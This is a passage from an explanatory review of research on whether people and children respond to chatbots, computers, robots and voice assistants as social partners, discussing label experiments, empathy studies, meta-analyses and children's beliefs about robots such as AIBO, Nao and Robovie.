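Another problem is that the researchers told participants the aim was to find out whether they would get along with the AI "if it were a real person", and the questionnaire asked them to rate the chatbots as if they were real people. The chatbots had instructions never to reveal that they were AIs. Castiello and colleagues conclude that participants responded as if the AI had a psychology, and note that they could have refused to by choosing "neutral". But a cooperative person does what a questionnaire asks, so the answers fit the view that people knowingly play along with a character.

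The chats were also brief, ending after ten minutes or 31 turns in the first two experiments and after 24 turns in the third, so the results can't show whether the preference would last for a month. Participants rated Alex and Pat side by side, a comparison that people using a single chatbot don't make. OneReach.ai, a conversational AI company, supplied the platform and part of the funding, and one of the researchers advises it, but according to the paper, funders had no role in the design or analysis.

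### A larger test, with opinions added

Eder and colleagues avoided several of these problems. In their preregistered experiment, 1,000 participants in Britain each talked for three to five minutes with one assistant running on GPT-5. The assistant was either extraverted or introverted, and argued either for or against a proposition such as higher taxes on the rich. Afterwards participants rated "the chatbot", without being asked to imagine a person.

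Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not improve ratings. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted assistant about equally. Introverts rated the introverted one as less competent, trustworthy and warm than extraverts did, the opposite of what similarity-attraction predicts. Eder and colleagues suggest that a quiet person may find it hard to keep a conversation going with a hesitant partner.

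Another possibility is that the introverted assistant was a caricature. It scored 1.13 out of 5, and few people who call themselves introverts would score that low. Introverted participants saw less of themselves in it than extraverted participants did. Castiello's third experiment copied each person's actual scores, which may be one reason it found a preference for similarity. The conversations also differed, and a partner's personality probably matters more in a friendly chat than in an argument about tax.

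Shared opinions mattered more than shared personality. Participants rated an assistant that agreed with them as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. In an analysis of the competence ratings that included both kinds of similarity, the effect was 0.19 standard deviations for a shared opinion and −0.06 for a shared personality. Part of the effect of shared opinions may not be social. Someone who favours taxing the rich already thinks the arguments for it are good, and so has a reason to think an assistant that makes them is competent. This explains less easily why the assistant also seemed warmer.

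Participants rated assistants that disagreed with them as less persuasive, yet their own opinions moved further towards those assistants' views. Some of that movement may have happened without persuasion, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again. After a chat with an assistant that disagreed, a milder answer looks like persuasion. A group that answered the questions twice without any chat would have shown how much of the movement came from this effect.

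## Do people treat machines as they treat people?

The Stanford experiments had no human partner for comparison, so they can show that people follow a social rule with a machine, but not whether people follow it as closely as they would with a person.

In the earlier example, people work 14 minutes for a computer that helped them and 12 for a different one. Suppose the researcher adds two more groups who get the same help from a student called Jonas, and that these people work 20 minutes for Jonas and 12 for a stranger. Being helped then adds two minutes of work for the computer and eight for Jonas. People do return the computer's favour, so CASA holds in its modest form, but the effect is only a quarter as large as it is with Jonas, so media do not equal real life.

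Adding a human comparison group to a study can also change what a design feature seems to achieve. Earlier research suggested that customers respond better to an automated agent that has a name. Gelbrich and colleagues point out that names improve service from human employees too, so a name may help both without narrowing the gap between them.

Researchers make the comparison in two ways. Some give one group a human partner and the other a machine that does the job equally well, though the two may look and sound different. Others send everyone the same messages and change only the *label*, which is what participants are told about who sent them. Any difference between the groups must then come from what participants believe about their partner.

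### One script, two labels

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, varied what 130 Stanford students were told about their conversation partner. Each student ranked the desert survival items and then discussed them by text, one at a time. The experimenter told some students that their partner was a computer program, and others that it was the student they had just sat down with, who was now in another room. All the replies came from the same prepared table.

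Students who thought they were writing to a person wrote longer comments than those who thought they were writing to a computer (35 words against 28) and spent more time on each one (89 seconds against 72). Two coders who didn't know what each student had been told read the transcripts and guessed correctly for 79% of them whether the student believed the partner was a person or a computer. The coders then counted statements about the relationship, such as compliments, remarks about oneself, commands and sarcasm. The average was 11.9 with a supposed person and 2.8 with a supposed computer, an effect of about *d* = 1.2. Comment length explains little of this difference, because the rate per word was still more than three times as high with a supposed person.

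However, the coders had based their categories on what had helped them guess, so they were counting the features that looked most different in these same transcripts. This probably inflates the gap. The word counts and times don't have this problem, and their effects are about half as large (roughly 0.55 and 0.64).

Half the replies were commanding and half were deferential. Students rated the commanding partner as more assertive whether it was labelled a person or a computer, much as participants in the 1995 experiment recognised a dominant computer. But they answered commands with advice and commands of their own only if they thought the partner was a person. Hostility was common only among assertive students whose assertive partner was labelled a person. They averaged nearly three hostile remarks each.

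The 2.8 statements that people addressed to a computer are weak evidence of a social response. The coders counted "Should be rated higher" as advice, and it is hard to discuss a ranking without writing something like that.

Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, also found a difference in behaviour but not in impressions. Forty students in California sat a mock job interview over an audio link. The interviewer was a recording of a man's voice, distorted so that it could pass for either a person on a poor connection or a speech program. Hidden-camera footage showed that students who thought the interviewer was human smiled during 13% of the questions, compared with 8% for those who thought it was a computer. They also added something to fill the silence after 47% of their answers, compared with 28%. The two groups gave the interviewer similar ratings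 for likeability and expertise and reported similar emotions. Students who got the job liked the interviewer more, whether they took it for a man or a computer.

With 20 students per label, the experiment would probably have missed a moderate difference in ratings. Only about a third of the "human" group said afterwards that they had believed the label, although the group still smiled more. Aharoni and Fridlund think the students treated the interviewer as human for the purposes of the interview, which resembles the pretence that Clark and Fischer describe. The judges also looked for signs of politeness, but the researchers dropped that measure for statistical reasons, so the study doesn't test the politeness rule that made CASA famous.

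### What 162 studies add up to

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, collected 162 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, that gave adults a human or a machine partner of equal ability. They pooled 468 effects from 146 of them. The table shows some of these effects. The effect size *g* is nearly the same as *d*, and a negative number means people gave the machine less than they gave the human.

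| Response | Machine compared with person (*g*) | Range compatible with the data | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting the partner with agency | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Rating the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Moral engagement, such as guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
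| Rating the partner likeable | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Enjoying the interaction | −0.18 | −0.69 to 0.32 | 7 |
| Trust, as a rating | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Trust, as behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Social alignment, such as copying movements or taking advice | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Performance on the task | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 | 23 |
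| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value a machine about as much as a person for what it does, but less for its own sake. Some of the findings of no clear difference between machines and people are more certain than others. The range for behavioural trust excludes even a small average effect of 0.2 in either direction, while the range for enjoyment is wide enough to include a fairly large preference for people.

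Someone can also do a puzzle equally well with a machine or a person without treating the machine as a social partner, so equal results are not always evidence for CASA. Disclosure and copying a partner's movements are better evidence, though Zhou and colleagues' category of alignment also includes taking advice, which people may do only because the advice is good.

The largest behavioural gap, in the dictator game, also has a simple explanation. One player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, so it makes sense to give less to a computer, which can't spend its share. This counts against the media equation, which implies that people shouldn't need to consider what a computer can spend. But people may still have given the computer something out of courtesy, because a negative *g* measures only how much less they gave it than they gave a person. Some evidence of courtesy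 towards computers comes from Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game in which the other players stop throwing to one of them. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which participants made up for this by throwing more to the excluded player when it was a computer character, though the effect was smaller than the one other researchers report for excluded people.

The pattern partly fits the threshold model of social influence, which predicts that believing a partner is human strengthens deliberate social responses, such as sharing, but not quick automatic ones. As predicted, people are more generous when they believe their partner is human, but they align with humans and machines to a similar degree. The job interview fits less well, because the label changed people's smiles but not their ratings, even though smiles seem more automatic.

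### When the gap shrinks

The ratings varied much more between studies than chance would explain, so Zhou and colleagues looked for conditions that changed the gap, and appearance was one of the clearest. People liked machines less than human partners when the two looked different (*g* = −0.54), and about equally when they looked the same (−0.06). The gap in perceived competence also shrank when they looked the same, from −0.61 to −0.17. It was larger for physical machines than for virtual ones, and larger face to face than through a computer. These effects probably overlap, since a robot in a room is physical, face to face and visibly unlike a person, and there were too few studies to test the conditions together.

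If appearance is what matters, much of people's coolness toward machines comes from how the machines look and sound, not from knowing they are machines. A text chatbot has no face, so the older robot studies may overstate how coolly people will rate one.

People asked to imagine dealing with a machine rated qualities such as its empathy and rapport well below a person's (−0.71), but in studies with a live exchange the difference disappeared (0.08). People seem to expect to mind a machine more than they do once they are talking to it, although the two kinds of study also differed in other ways. In contests or disputes, people were more satisfied with a machine opponent than with a human one (0.49, from six studies), perhaps because losing to a machine is less embarrassing.

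No participant characteristic reliably changed the gap, but the samples were mostly Western adults who met their partner only once. The search ended in February 2024 and found no eligible studies of generative AI. Most of the machines followed rules or were secretly operated by a person. The results are therefore a baseline for earlier kinds of machines and a poor guide to how people respond to chatbots like ChatGPT.

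Marketing research suggests the same on a larger scale. In *Automated Versus Human Agents*, Gelbrich and colleagues pooled 943 effects from 327 studies with 281,954 respondents, comparing robots, chatbots and recommendation algorithms with human staff. Customers tended to rate the machines lower as agents, but machines and people had about the same effect on what customers chose or bought.

Similar sales by machines and people give the media equation only limited support, because a customer who buys the same coffee from a robot as from a barista may simply want coffee. Gelbrich and colleagues found that seeming humanlike clearly helped only one of the three kinds of machine they compared (robots, chatbots and algorithms) and could even harm another, while machine qualities such as speed and constant availability could help all three. The conditions that made a machine equal to a person also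 differed between the three kinds, and sometimes worked in opposite directions, so a result about robot waiters is weak evidence about online advisers.

### A fast friendship with an invented student

LLM chatbots have since made it possible to vary the label independently of the *source*, the person or program that actually wrote the words. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They had 492 German students follow the *fast friends procedure*, in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Participants answered eight questions by text and read their partner's answer to each. They rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from separate to almost completely overlapping.

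None of the participants had a live partner. The researchers had collected the human answers from students in a laboratory and kept those of three men and three women. For the AI answers, they prompted Google's PaLM 2 model in February 2024 to invent six typical 25-year-old students and answer as them. Short random delays made the exchange seem live.

In the first study, all participants were told that their partner was human. After small talk, closeness did not differ significantly between the AI's answers (3.8) and the students' (4.3). After "deep talk", on subjects such as one's most treasured memory, participants felt closer to the partner when the AI had written the answers (4.48 against 3.85, *d* about 0.36). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and Kleinert and colleagues think this openness produced the closeness. That explanation is plausible,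 but the study compared six invented characters with six real students, who may have been more guarded about strangers reading their memories.

The second study used only deep talk and told some participants that their partner was an AI. Those participants felt less close to their partner than participants with a supposedly human partner did (3.72 against 4.17, about *d* = 0.24), regardless of whether a human or an AI had written the answers. They also wrote about 8% less. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people make less effort with an AI and so feel less close to it, though people could equally write less because they feel less close.

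Participants ended up feeling 0.45 points closer to a partner labelled "human" than to one labelled "AI", but more than half of that gap existed before the personal questions began. They had first rated closeness after reading only their partner's name, age, home and subject of study. From there, closeness rose by about 1.0 point with an "AI" and 1.2 with a "human".

The paper's title says the AI did better "only when labelled as human", but the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant. The averages fit the title, since under the AI label the two sets of answers scored nearly the same, at about 3.7. A larger study is needed to test whether the label matters.

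Writing the answers in advance isolates the effect of the label, because both groups read identical words. But it also meant that neither the real students nor the AI could adapt their answers to what the participant had said, so the experiment leaves out responsiveness, which may be a text chatbot's strongest social cue.

Another difficulty is that participants who were told their partner was an AI still met an invented 25-year-old student with a name, a home town and treasured memories. An AI has no such past, so participants may have felt close to a character. People might feel less close to ChatGPT because it doesn't normally present itself as a student from Germany, or closer because it answers them. Participants also played a game of trust for real money, but nearly half handed over the maximum, so the researchers dropped the measure, leaving only an impression of closeness after about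 a quarter of an hour.

### Empathy with a human or an AI label

Labels have a similar effect when people ask for sympathy. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after it, when they thought a person had sent it. The more they suspected that the "person" had used AI, the less empathic they found it.

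Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the first of the nine studies with a newer model and 272 people. Participants waited 60 seconds while a person or an AI supposedly wrote to them. The effect was *d* = 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original, so it is among the better-supported findings here. The penalty for an AI label is still modest, since replies with that label averaged above 8 out of 10 for empathy in Zhao's data. It appeared mainly in ratings of whether the sender shared the participant's feelings and cared, and less in ratings of understanding.

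People who rate replies for empathy without being told who wrote them tend to prefer the machine's. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters found replies from three language models more empathic than human ones by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the paper cites a meta-analysis of 19 effects with an average of 0.54. This advantage is about as large as the penalty for labeling a reply as AI-written, so the two should roughly cancel out when an AI writes openly as an AI.

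In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) ran two preregistered experiments, with 641 and 500 people. Participants rated relationship advice written by people or GPT-4, with labels that identified the source correctly or incorrectly. They rated the AI's advice higher for quality, understanding and wish to help, whatever the label. In the first experiment, correctly labelled AI advice averaged 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.64 for correctly labelled human advice. The human advice scored higher only on sharing the other person's feelings (3.46 against 3.23).

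Festor and colleagues report no significant effect of the label in their first experiment and small effects on quality (*d* = 0.26) and shared feelings (0.21) in their second. They see this as a challenge to Rubin's result. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because all eight averages in the first experiment were lower under the AI label than under the human one, and they had set a strict threshold for significance. Almost a third of the original participants in that experiment couldn't recall the label.

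The bigger difference is that Rubin's participants had confided something of their own and were waiting for an answer, while Festor's were grading advice to a stranger. So a label that hardly matters to people grading advice may matter a good deal to somebody who is upset. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* adds that people still tend to prefer empathy from a person, even when they have to wait for it.

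Random assignment may exaggerate the penalty compared with everyday use, because it gives an AI to some people who wanted a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said which partner they would like and then talked for five minutes with a person or an AI. Getting the partner they wanted improved the conversation for those who talked to an AI but made no significant difference for those who talked to a person. However, only the partner was assigned at random, and people who ask for an AI may enjoy talking to one more than other people do.

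A name may have some of the same effect as the label. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, "Sam", supposedly a research assistant, and "Chatbot D12". They wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, but rated D12 slightly friendlier. Most suspected that both were chatbots, so belief in a human partner can't be the whole explanation. Participants may have responded to the friendlier name, or done what they thought the researchers expected. Zhou and colleagues found an average effect on disclosure close to zero across nine studies, and a study of 22 people is too small to outweigh that result.

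### The argument that chatbots are already too humanlike

In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) argue that comparisons of this kind are becoming less useful. Language models now match or exceed most people at writing persuasively and empathetically, they can play almost any character, and people often can't tell them from a person in conversation. Since these humanlike abilities are real, they think that calls to stop anthropomorphising chatbots "will fall flat". They worry that users will confide in chatbots and that companies will exploit this trust, for instance by having a companion casually recommend a product. They want the law to require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but don't expect this to be enough, so they also propose a test that would rate how humanlike each system is.

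Peter and colleagues' case is stronger for noticing a humanlike manner than for inferring a mind behind it. They say that language models have no true empathy, which is the sort of thing a warning would tell users. Many users seem to know this. In the interviews reported in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants called a chatbot's empathy programmed, and most thought it lacked caring. One said that with AI "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" in the empathy because it is comforting.

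Peter and colleagues could answer that knowing a partner is a machine doesn't protect people, and some evidence supports this. Students' feelings of closeness rose by a full point with partners they took for an AI, and an approving reply swayed Cheng's participants just as much when they thought an AI had written it. But people smile less, write less, share less money and feel less cared for when they believe their partner is a machine. Disclosure therefore changes how people behave, though it doesn't make them treat a chatbot like an ordinary appliance.

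The proposed rating has a weaker basis because it depends on the assumption that a more humanlike chatbot has more power over its users. But in the six-country experiment with GPT-4o, a humanlike design did not change trust. A score for the chatbot alone would also leave out the label and the user's wish to talk to an AI, both of which changed how people responded in these experiments.

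## Children with robots and voice assistants

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far was an adult. Children might treat machines differently because they know less about how machines work, because they are still learning which things are alive, or because they are good at pretending. These possibilities lead to different predictions.

Suppose Nora, aged five, covers the family's robot vacuum cleaner with a tea towel every night so that it won't get cold. If she does this because she doesn't know what is inside, seeing the motor and battery should make her stop, and children who know a lot about machines should treat them less socially than other children of the same age do. If she hasn't worked out what makes something alive, seeing the motor won't help much, and she should make similar mistakes about the sun or a river. If she is pretending, she will do the same for her teddy bear, and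 she may think her father silly for asking whether vacuum cleaners really feel the cold.

In the 1920s, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued that young children are animists, who attribute life and feelings to lifeless things, and that movement is one of their main clues. Later psychologists thought children understood more. *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life* (Bernstein, 2006) reviews research suggesting that children have a "naive theory" of biology, a connected set of ideas about living things that they use to predict what something new will be like. In a study by Richards and Siegler, children aged four to seven mostly linked life with features that only animals have, such as movement, while those aged eight to eleven also mentioned eating and growth, which plants share. A robot is hard for the younger group to classify because it moves by itself but never eats or grows.

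### The Stanford experiments with schoolchildren

*The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's project at the University of Saskatchewan, was the most direct test of CASA with children. Chiasson repeated the praise, politeness and teammate experiments with 39 children aged 10 to 12, from two classes at a Saskatoon school, and with 33 university students.

Each participant did three simplified tasks in about an hour. In a guessing game, the computer gave either praise or neutral feedback. In a lesson about animals, participants rated the computer either on its own screen or on paper. In a short version of the desert survival problem, they chose five items, saw the computer's opinions and could then change their choices. Some were told beforehand that the computer was their teammate.

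Praise raised the students' ratings by about half a point on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on the children's. Children's ratings were only about 0.15 points kinder on screen than on paper, and students' ratings hardly differed. Children with a computer teammate gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than other children, and students with one gave ratings about 0.2 points higher than other students, but neither difference was significant. Chiasson and Gutwin (2005) published the praise and teammate results in *Testing the media equation with children* and reported no evidence that social features in software significantly affected children.

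Two results in the thesis don't fit that summary. Children rated the computer about half a point higher when they gave their opinion on the screen, a significant difference in the direction expected from the Stanford politeness experiment. Children with a computer teammate also changed 2.3 of their five desert items on average, compared with 1.7 for other children. Based on the spread of scores in the thesis, this effect was about *d* = 0.8, close to the 0.9 for the same kind of behaviour in the original experiment. The students showed no such effect. Chiasson made many comparisons, so one or two significant results could be due to chance. But the number of changed items was the only measure of what children did, and the other measures all came from a questionnaire.

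The study was also small, with about 20 children in each condition. It could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.9 or more, far above the average of 0.36 for humanlike cues in chatbots.

Chiasson offers three explanations for the weak results. There may be no effect, perhaps because children who grow up with computers aren't fooled by a machine's social cues, or because they enjoy computers so much that nothing can raise their ratings further. The effect may be real but too small for the study to detect. Or the study's design may have hidden a real effect. The children worked in pairs in one room, where some chatted and others rushed to catch up with their partner. Some only skimmed the text and may have missed the praise. The children were also delighted to be out of class and may have wanted to please the experimenter.

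The children's high ratings make it hard to choose between these explanations. They gave the top mark in 33% of their answers, compared with no more than 13% for the students, and they rated the computer and themselves higher than the students did in all three studies, whatever the computer did. Chiasson suggests that children may respond so socially to any computer that extra cues add nothing. In that case, their ratings wouldn't change with the computer's behavior. The same would be true if they didn't respond socially at all, so the questionnaires can't distinguish the two possibilities.

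Chiasson's evidence for a small real effect is that almost all the differences, significant or not, pointed in the predicted direction. This is weaker than it sounds, because answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together. A few cheerful children in the teammate group would raise all of its averages.

Bracken and Lombard (2004), in *Social Presence and Children*, found a clearer effect of praise in 42 children aged 8 to 10. Children praised by a computer did better on recall and recognition tests than those given neutral feedback. A memory test is a better measure than a questionnaire because children can't do well on it just by being nice. But Chiasson, discussing an earlier report of what seems to be the same experiment, points out that the praise filled the screen in large coloured letters, while the neutral feedback appeared in small black type in a small window. The children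 may have remembered more because the bright screens made them more alert. Only four of the eleven predictions in the earlier report passed even a lenient test of significance.

Age may also matter. According to research that Chiasson cites, children begin to doubt praise for easy tasks at around age eleven. Bracken and Lombard's children were younger than that, while many of Chiasson's were close to eleven.

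### What children say about robots

Chiasson's children rated computers, which few people think are alive. Robots move, and Bernstein tested whether that makes a difference to children by studying 60 visitors aged 4 to 7 at the Children's Museum of Pittsburgh. Each child had eight cards, one each for a person, a cat, a plant, a doll, a computer, a calculator, a humanoid robot and a wheeled rover. For each question, such as which things need food or water, the child put a penny on every card that fitted.

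All the children said the person and the cat were alive, and 63% said the plant was. The figure was 42% for the humanoid, 37% for the rover, 13% for the computer and 5% for the doll. More than 95% of those who called a robot alive also said it came from a factory. When Bernstein asked 22 of them how they knew the humanoid was alive, 12 mentioned movement.

Few of the children who called the humanoid alive can have meant that it was alive in the way a cat is, because only 5% of the whole group thought it could grow and only 7% thought it needed food. Many more (60%) said it could think. The children may have used "alive" to mean something like "able to go by itself", which would also explain why more than a third of them did not call the plant alive. Their answers may therefore not be animism in Piaget's sense, although they resemble it.

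Lack of knowledge about machines explains children's attributions less well. Bernstein asked parents about their children's experience with robot toys, books and exhibitions. The 26 children with the most experience credited the humanoid with 3.5 of five abilities (thinking, learning, remembering, planning and calculating), compared with 2.5 for the others. They didn't credit it with more biological features. They may have learned from experience, correctly, that machines can calculate and remember. Gender could also explain some of the difference, though, because 21 of the 26 were boys, compared with 10 of the other 34.

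*The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023) reports a study in which 127 American children aged 4 to 11 watched short videos of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. After each video, children answered questions about the machine on a scale from 0 ("no") to 3 ("yes, a lot"). The researchers found three groups of questions that children tended to answer alike. *Experience* covered feelings and sensations such as pain, hunger and fear, *mind* covered abilities such as thinking and knowing good from bad, and *moral treatment* covered whether it was wrong to hit the machine or yell at it.

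Nao averaged 1.2 for mind, Alexa 1.1 and the Roomba 0.7. Scores for experience were lower, at 0.8 for Nao and 0.35 for the Roomba. The pattern of answers also varied between machines. Children who believed Alexa could get upset tended to believe it could also think, but this belief was only weakly related to whether they thought it could feel hunger or pain. So the children who thought Alexa had a mind seem to have imagined one without a body.

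Mind scores fell by about 0.16 with each year of age, or about 1.1 points between the ages of 4 and 11. In one story, the Roomba ran over somebody's toe while cleaning. Almost no one thought it had done so on purpose, but 74% said that it could have chosen not to, and 82% said the same of Nao. By the age of 10, children no longer favoured that answer.

Children's contact with such devices, as reported by their parents, made no significant difference once Flanagan and colleagues controlled for age, but a child can use Alexa for years without learning how it works. Explaining the word "programmed" didn't seem to help either. Of the 16 children to whom the experimenter explained it, 13 then said that a machine could go against its program, compared with about half of the others. But most of those 16 had seemed confused to begin with.

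Scores for moral treatment were almost identical for the three machines, at 1.8 to 1.95. If children objected to hitting a machine because they thought it would feel pain, they should have objected more to hitting Nao, which they thought felt more. Some may have been worried about damaging property. One 10-year-old said that yelling was wrong because "the microphone sensors might break", and another because the robot would "feel really sad". Both answers count as moral concern on the scale.

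Flanagan and colleagues also acknowledge that their yes-or-no questions can't distinguish a child who believes a Roomba feels pain from one who just says yes. They didn't ask about a simpler machine, such as a toaster or lamp, which would have helped show how often children just said yes.

### A robot dog and a stuffed dog

In *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave 80 children, aged from just under three to just over six, a session of about 45 minutes with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and, for comparison, an ordinary plush dog of about the same size. An interviewer asked questions as the children played, and the researchers later counted the children's actions from video.

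| | Robot dog | Stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| **What children said (average share agreeing)** | | |
| It is alive or can die | 25% | 20% |
| It has biological properties, such as eating | 46% | 48% |
| It has mental states, such as happiness | 66% | 64% |
| It can be a friend | 76% | 82% |
| It deserves moral treatment | 63% | 67% |
| **What children did (number of times)** | | |
| Showed affection, such as petting or hugging | 294 | 310 |
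| Explored it | 221 | 150 |
| Startled or backed away | 143 | 1 |
| Tried to get it to respond | over 660 | 180 |
| Handled it roughly | 39 | 184 |
| Made it move or speak themselves | 20 | 207 |

The children said nearly the same things about the stuffed dog and AIBO, the robot dog, but they behaved very differently with them. They hopped the stuffed dog across the floor and sometimes thumped it, while they spoke to AIBO and waited for an answer. One child put a ball in front of AIBO and said, "Kick it!" Someone who had only the children's answers would probably conclude that they were pretending with both dogs, since few people think a five-year-old really believes a plush dog gets hungry.

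Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence against pretence, and compare the behaviour with what one would expect towards a live dog. They treat flinching as a sign that the children thought AIBO might be a threat. But adults also jump back from a garage door that starts to close on them. AIBO did move without warning and chase balls, so a child who took it for a clever machine could have behaved in the same way. The study had no live dog for comparison, so it can show that children treated a robot differently from a toy, but not how close they came to treating it as an animal.

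### Between alive and not alive

The AIBO study led Kahn and colleagues to suggest that robots may belong to a new category. Asking a child whether a robot is alive or not alive may be like asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. The robot seems alive in some respects and not in others, but the child may experience it as a single new kind of thing for which English has no word, just as people see orange as one color rather than patches of red and yellow. On this view, children are noticing that neither "alive" nor "not alive" fits, rather than making the mistake Piaget described of treating machines as living things.

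The children in Bernstein's study thought that robots came from factories and could think but couldn't grow, which seems to support the idea that children put robots in a category between living and nonliving things. But the evidence comes mostly from fixed-choice questions, which can suggest such a category even if no child holds it. If a quarter of children say that AIBO is alive and the rest say that it isn't, the group average falls in between, though each child may have an ordinary opinion. Children who are unsure will guess, and their guesses also produce a middling average.

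A scale with more points doesn't remove the problem. Flanagan and colleagues asked children whether Nao was more like a person or a computer, on a scale from 0 (a computer, "a lot") to 5 (a person, "a lot"). The average was 2.1, near the middle, but the standard deviation was 1.7, about what it would be if each of the six points had been equally popular. The average therefore mostly reflects disagreement, and is little evidence of how many children thought of Nao as something in between.

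Children's answers also depend heavily on how they are asked. About two-thirds of the children in the AIBO study credited a stuffed dog with mental states, while only 3% of those in Bernstein's study said that a doll could think and 12% that it could feel happy or sad. Bernstein's participants were a little older, but the main difference is probably that they had a cat, a person and a doll in front of them to compare. The children in the AIBO study were answering questions about a toy in their arms, which is close to an invitation to pretend.

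Bernstein's study is still the best evidence that children regard robots as unusual. Her method kept attributions to the doll near zero, yet two-fifths of the children put a penny on the humanoid. To test whether these children place robots in a separate category, researchers could offer a third answer, such as "alive in a way, but not like a dog", for robots, flames, cars and plants. If the same children chose it for robots a month later, extended it to a robot they had never seen, and seldom used it for cars, the category would be more than a product of the questions.

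### Robovie and the closet

The psychologists who studied AIBO later asked how children would view a robot that objected to its treatment. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, Rachel Severson and her lab mates got the idea from watching a film scene involving a closet. People don't mind putting a broom in a closet, so the researchers wondered whether a robot is more like a broom or a person.

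In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot roughly 90 centimetres tall. An experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in a guessing game and put the robot in a closet. According to Techli's *Don't Put My Robot Friend In The Scary Closet*, Robovie protested that this wasn't fair and that it should be able to finish the round, and added, "I'm scared of being in the closet." Afterwards, each child had an interview of about 50 minutes.

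All 90 children behaved socially towards Robovie during the session, both verbally and physically. In the interviews, most said it was intelligent and had feelings. The age trend continued into the teens. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom note in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* that the 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see Robovie as having a mind and a moral claim on others.

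The interview answers probably come closer to considered beliefs than the other children's replies to quick questions, because 50 minutes gives a child time to think. It is less clear what those beliefs were about, because the children thought Robovie was acting on its own when two technicians were controlling it from another room, as Live Science's *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids* reports. A child who thought the conversation showed intelligence was right, but the intelligence was the technicians'. Like adults in other experiments with hidden operators, the children were mistaken, not pretending.

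Robovie had also said that it was scared. Some children may have said it had feelings because it had told them so, and most 9-year-olds have little experience with machines that falsely claim to be afraid. Every session ended with the protest. Without a comparison group in which Robovie went into the closet quietly, the study couldn't show how much of the children's sympathy depended on those few sentences.

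### Going along with a machine

Children also seem more willing than adults to defer to a robot. In 2018 the roboticist Anna-Lisa Vollmer and her colleagues reported that children went along with robots' wrong answers but adults did not. Similarly, Chiasson found that children moved towards a computer teammate's choices and students didn't.

A child who goes along with robots' wrong answer may be responding socially or may just be mistaken about who knows best. She may not want to be the odd one out, even among robots, or she may assume that robots see better than she does, much as she assumes that a calculator adds better. Having her answer in private would reduce the pressure to fit in but not her trust in the robots' eyesight. Chiasson's teammate result is easier to interpret because both groups of children saw advice from a computer, and only one group heard that the computer was on their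 side.

Appearance alone may not matter much to children. In *Conversing with children* (Hyde, Kiesler and colleagues, 2014), 69 children aged 4 to 10 had two conversations with the same adult, who appeared once as herself on video and once as a cartoon character. The children talked, looked and gestured in much the same way both times, though they said they preferred the person. This is weaker support for the media equation than it may seem, because a human being was listening and replying through the cartoon. The experiment shows that a drawn face doesn't put children off a good conversation, but it didn't test how they would talk to a program, which in 2014 would have followed them much less well.

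### Doubts about Alexa

Children can be friendly towards a machine and still doubt what it tells them. *Why kids don't trust Alexa* (Basu, 2019) describes how the psychologist Judith Danovitch overheard her four-year-old son ask Siri what colour shirt he was wearing. Danovitch says he also thought Alexa was a tiny woman who lived in the kitchen. If he thought of Siri as a person too, his question made sense, because a person in the room could see his shirt.

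In a study by Danovitch and two colleagues, Chinese children aged 5 to 8 heard conflicting answers to questions such as how many days Mars takes to orbit the sun. When their teacher's answer was 700 and the answer attributed to the internet was 600 (the correct answer is 687), they overwhelmingly believed the teacher. They also trusted other children over the internet, though they knew that their friends knew no more than they did. This is good evidence of caution, but not specifically about voice assistants. "The internet" has no name, voice or manners, so the study can't show whether those cues would have made the children more trusting.

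Silvia Lovato's research, which Basu also describes, did involve voice assistants. American children of about the same age tested the devices by asking about unicorns and other fantasy creatures. The assistants often answered that they didn't know, which made them seem less reliable.

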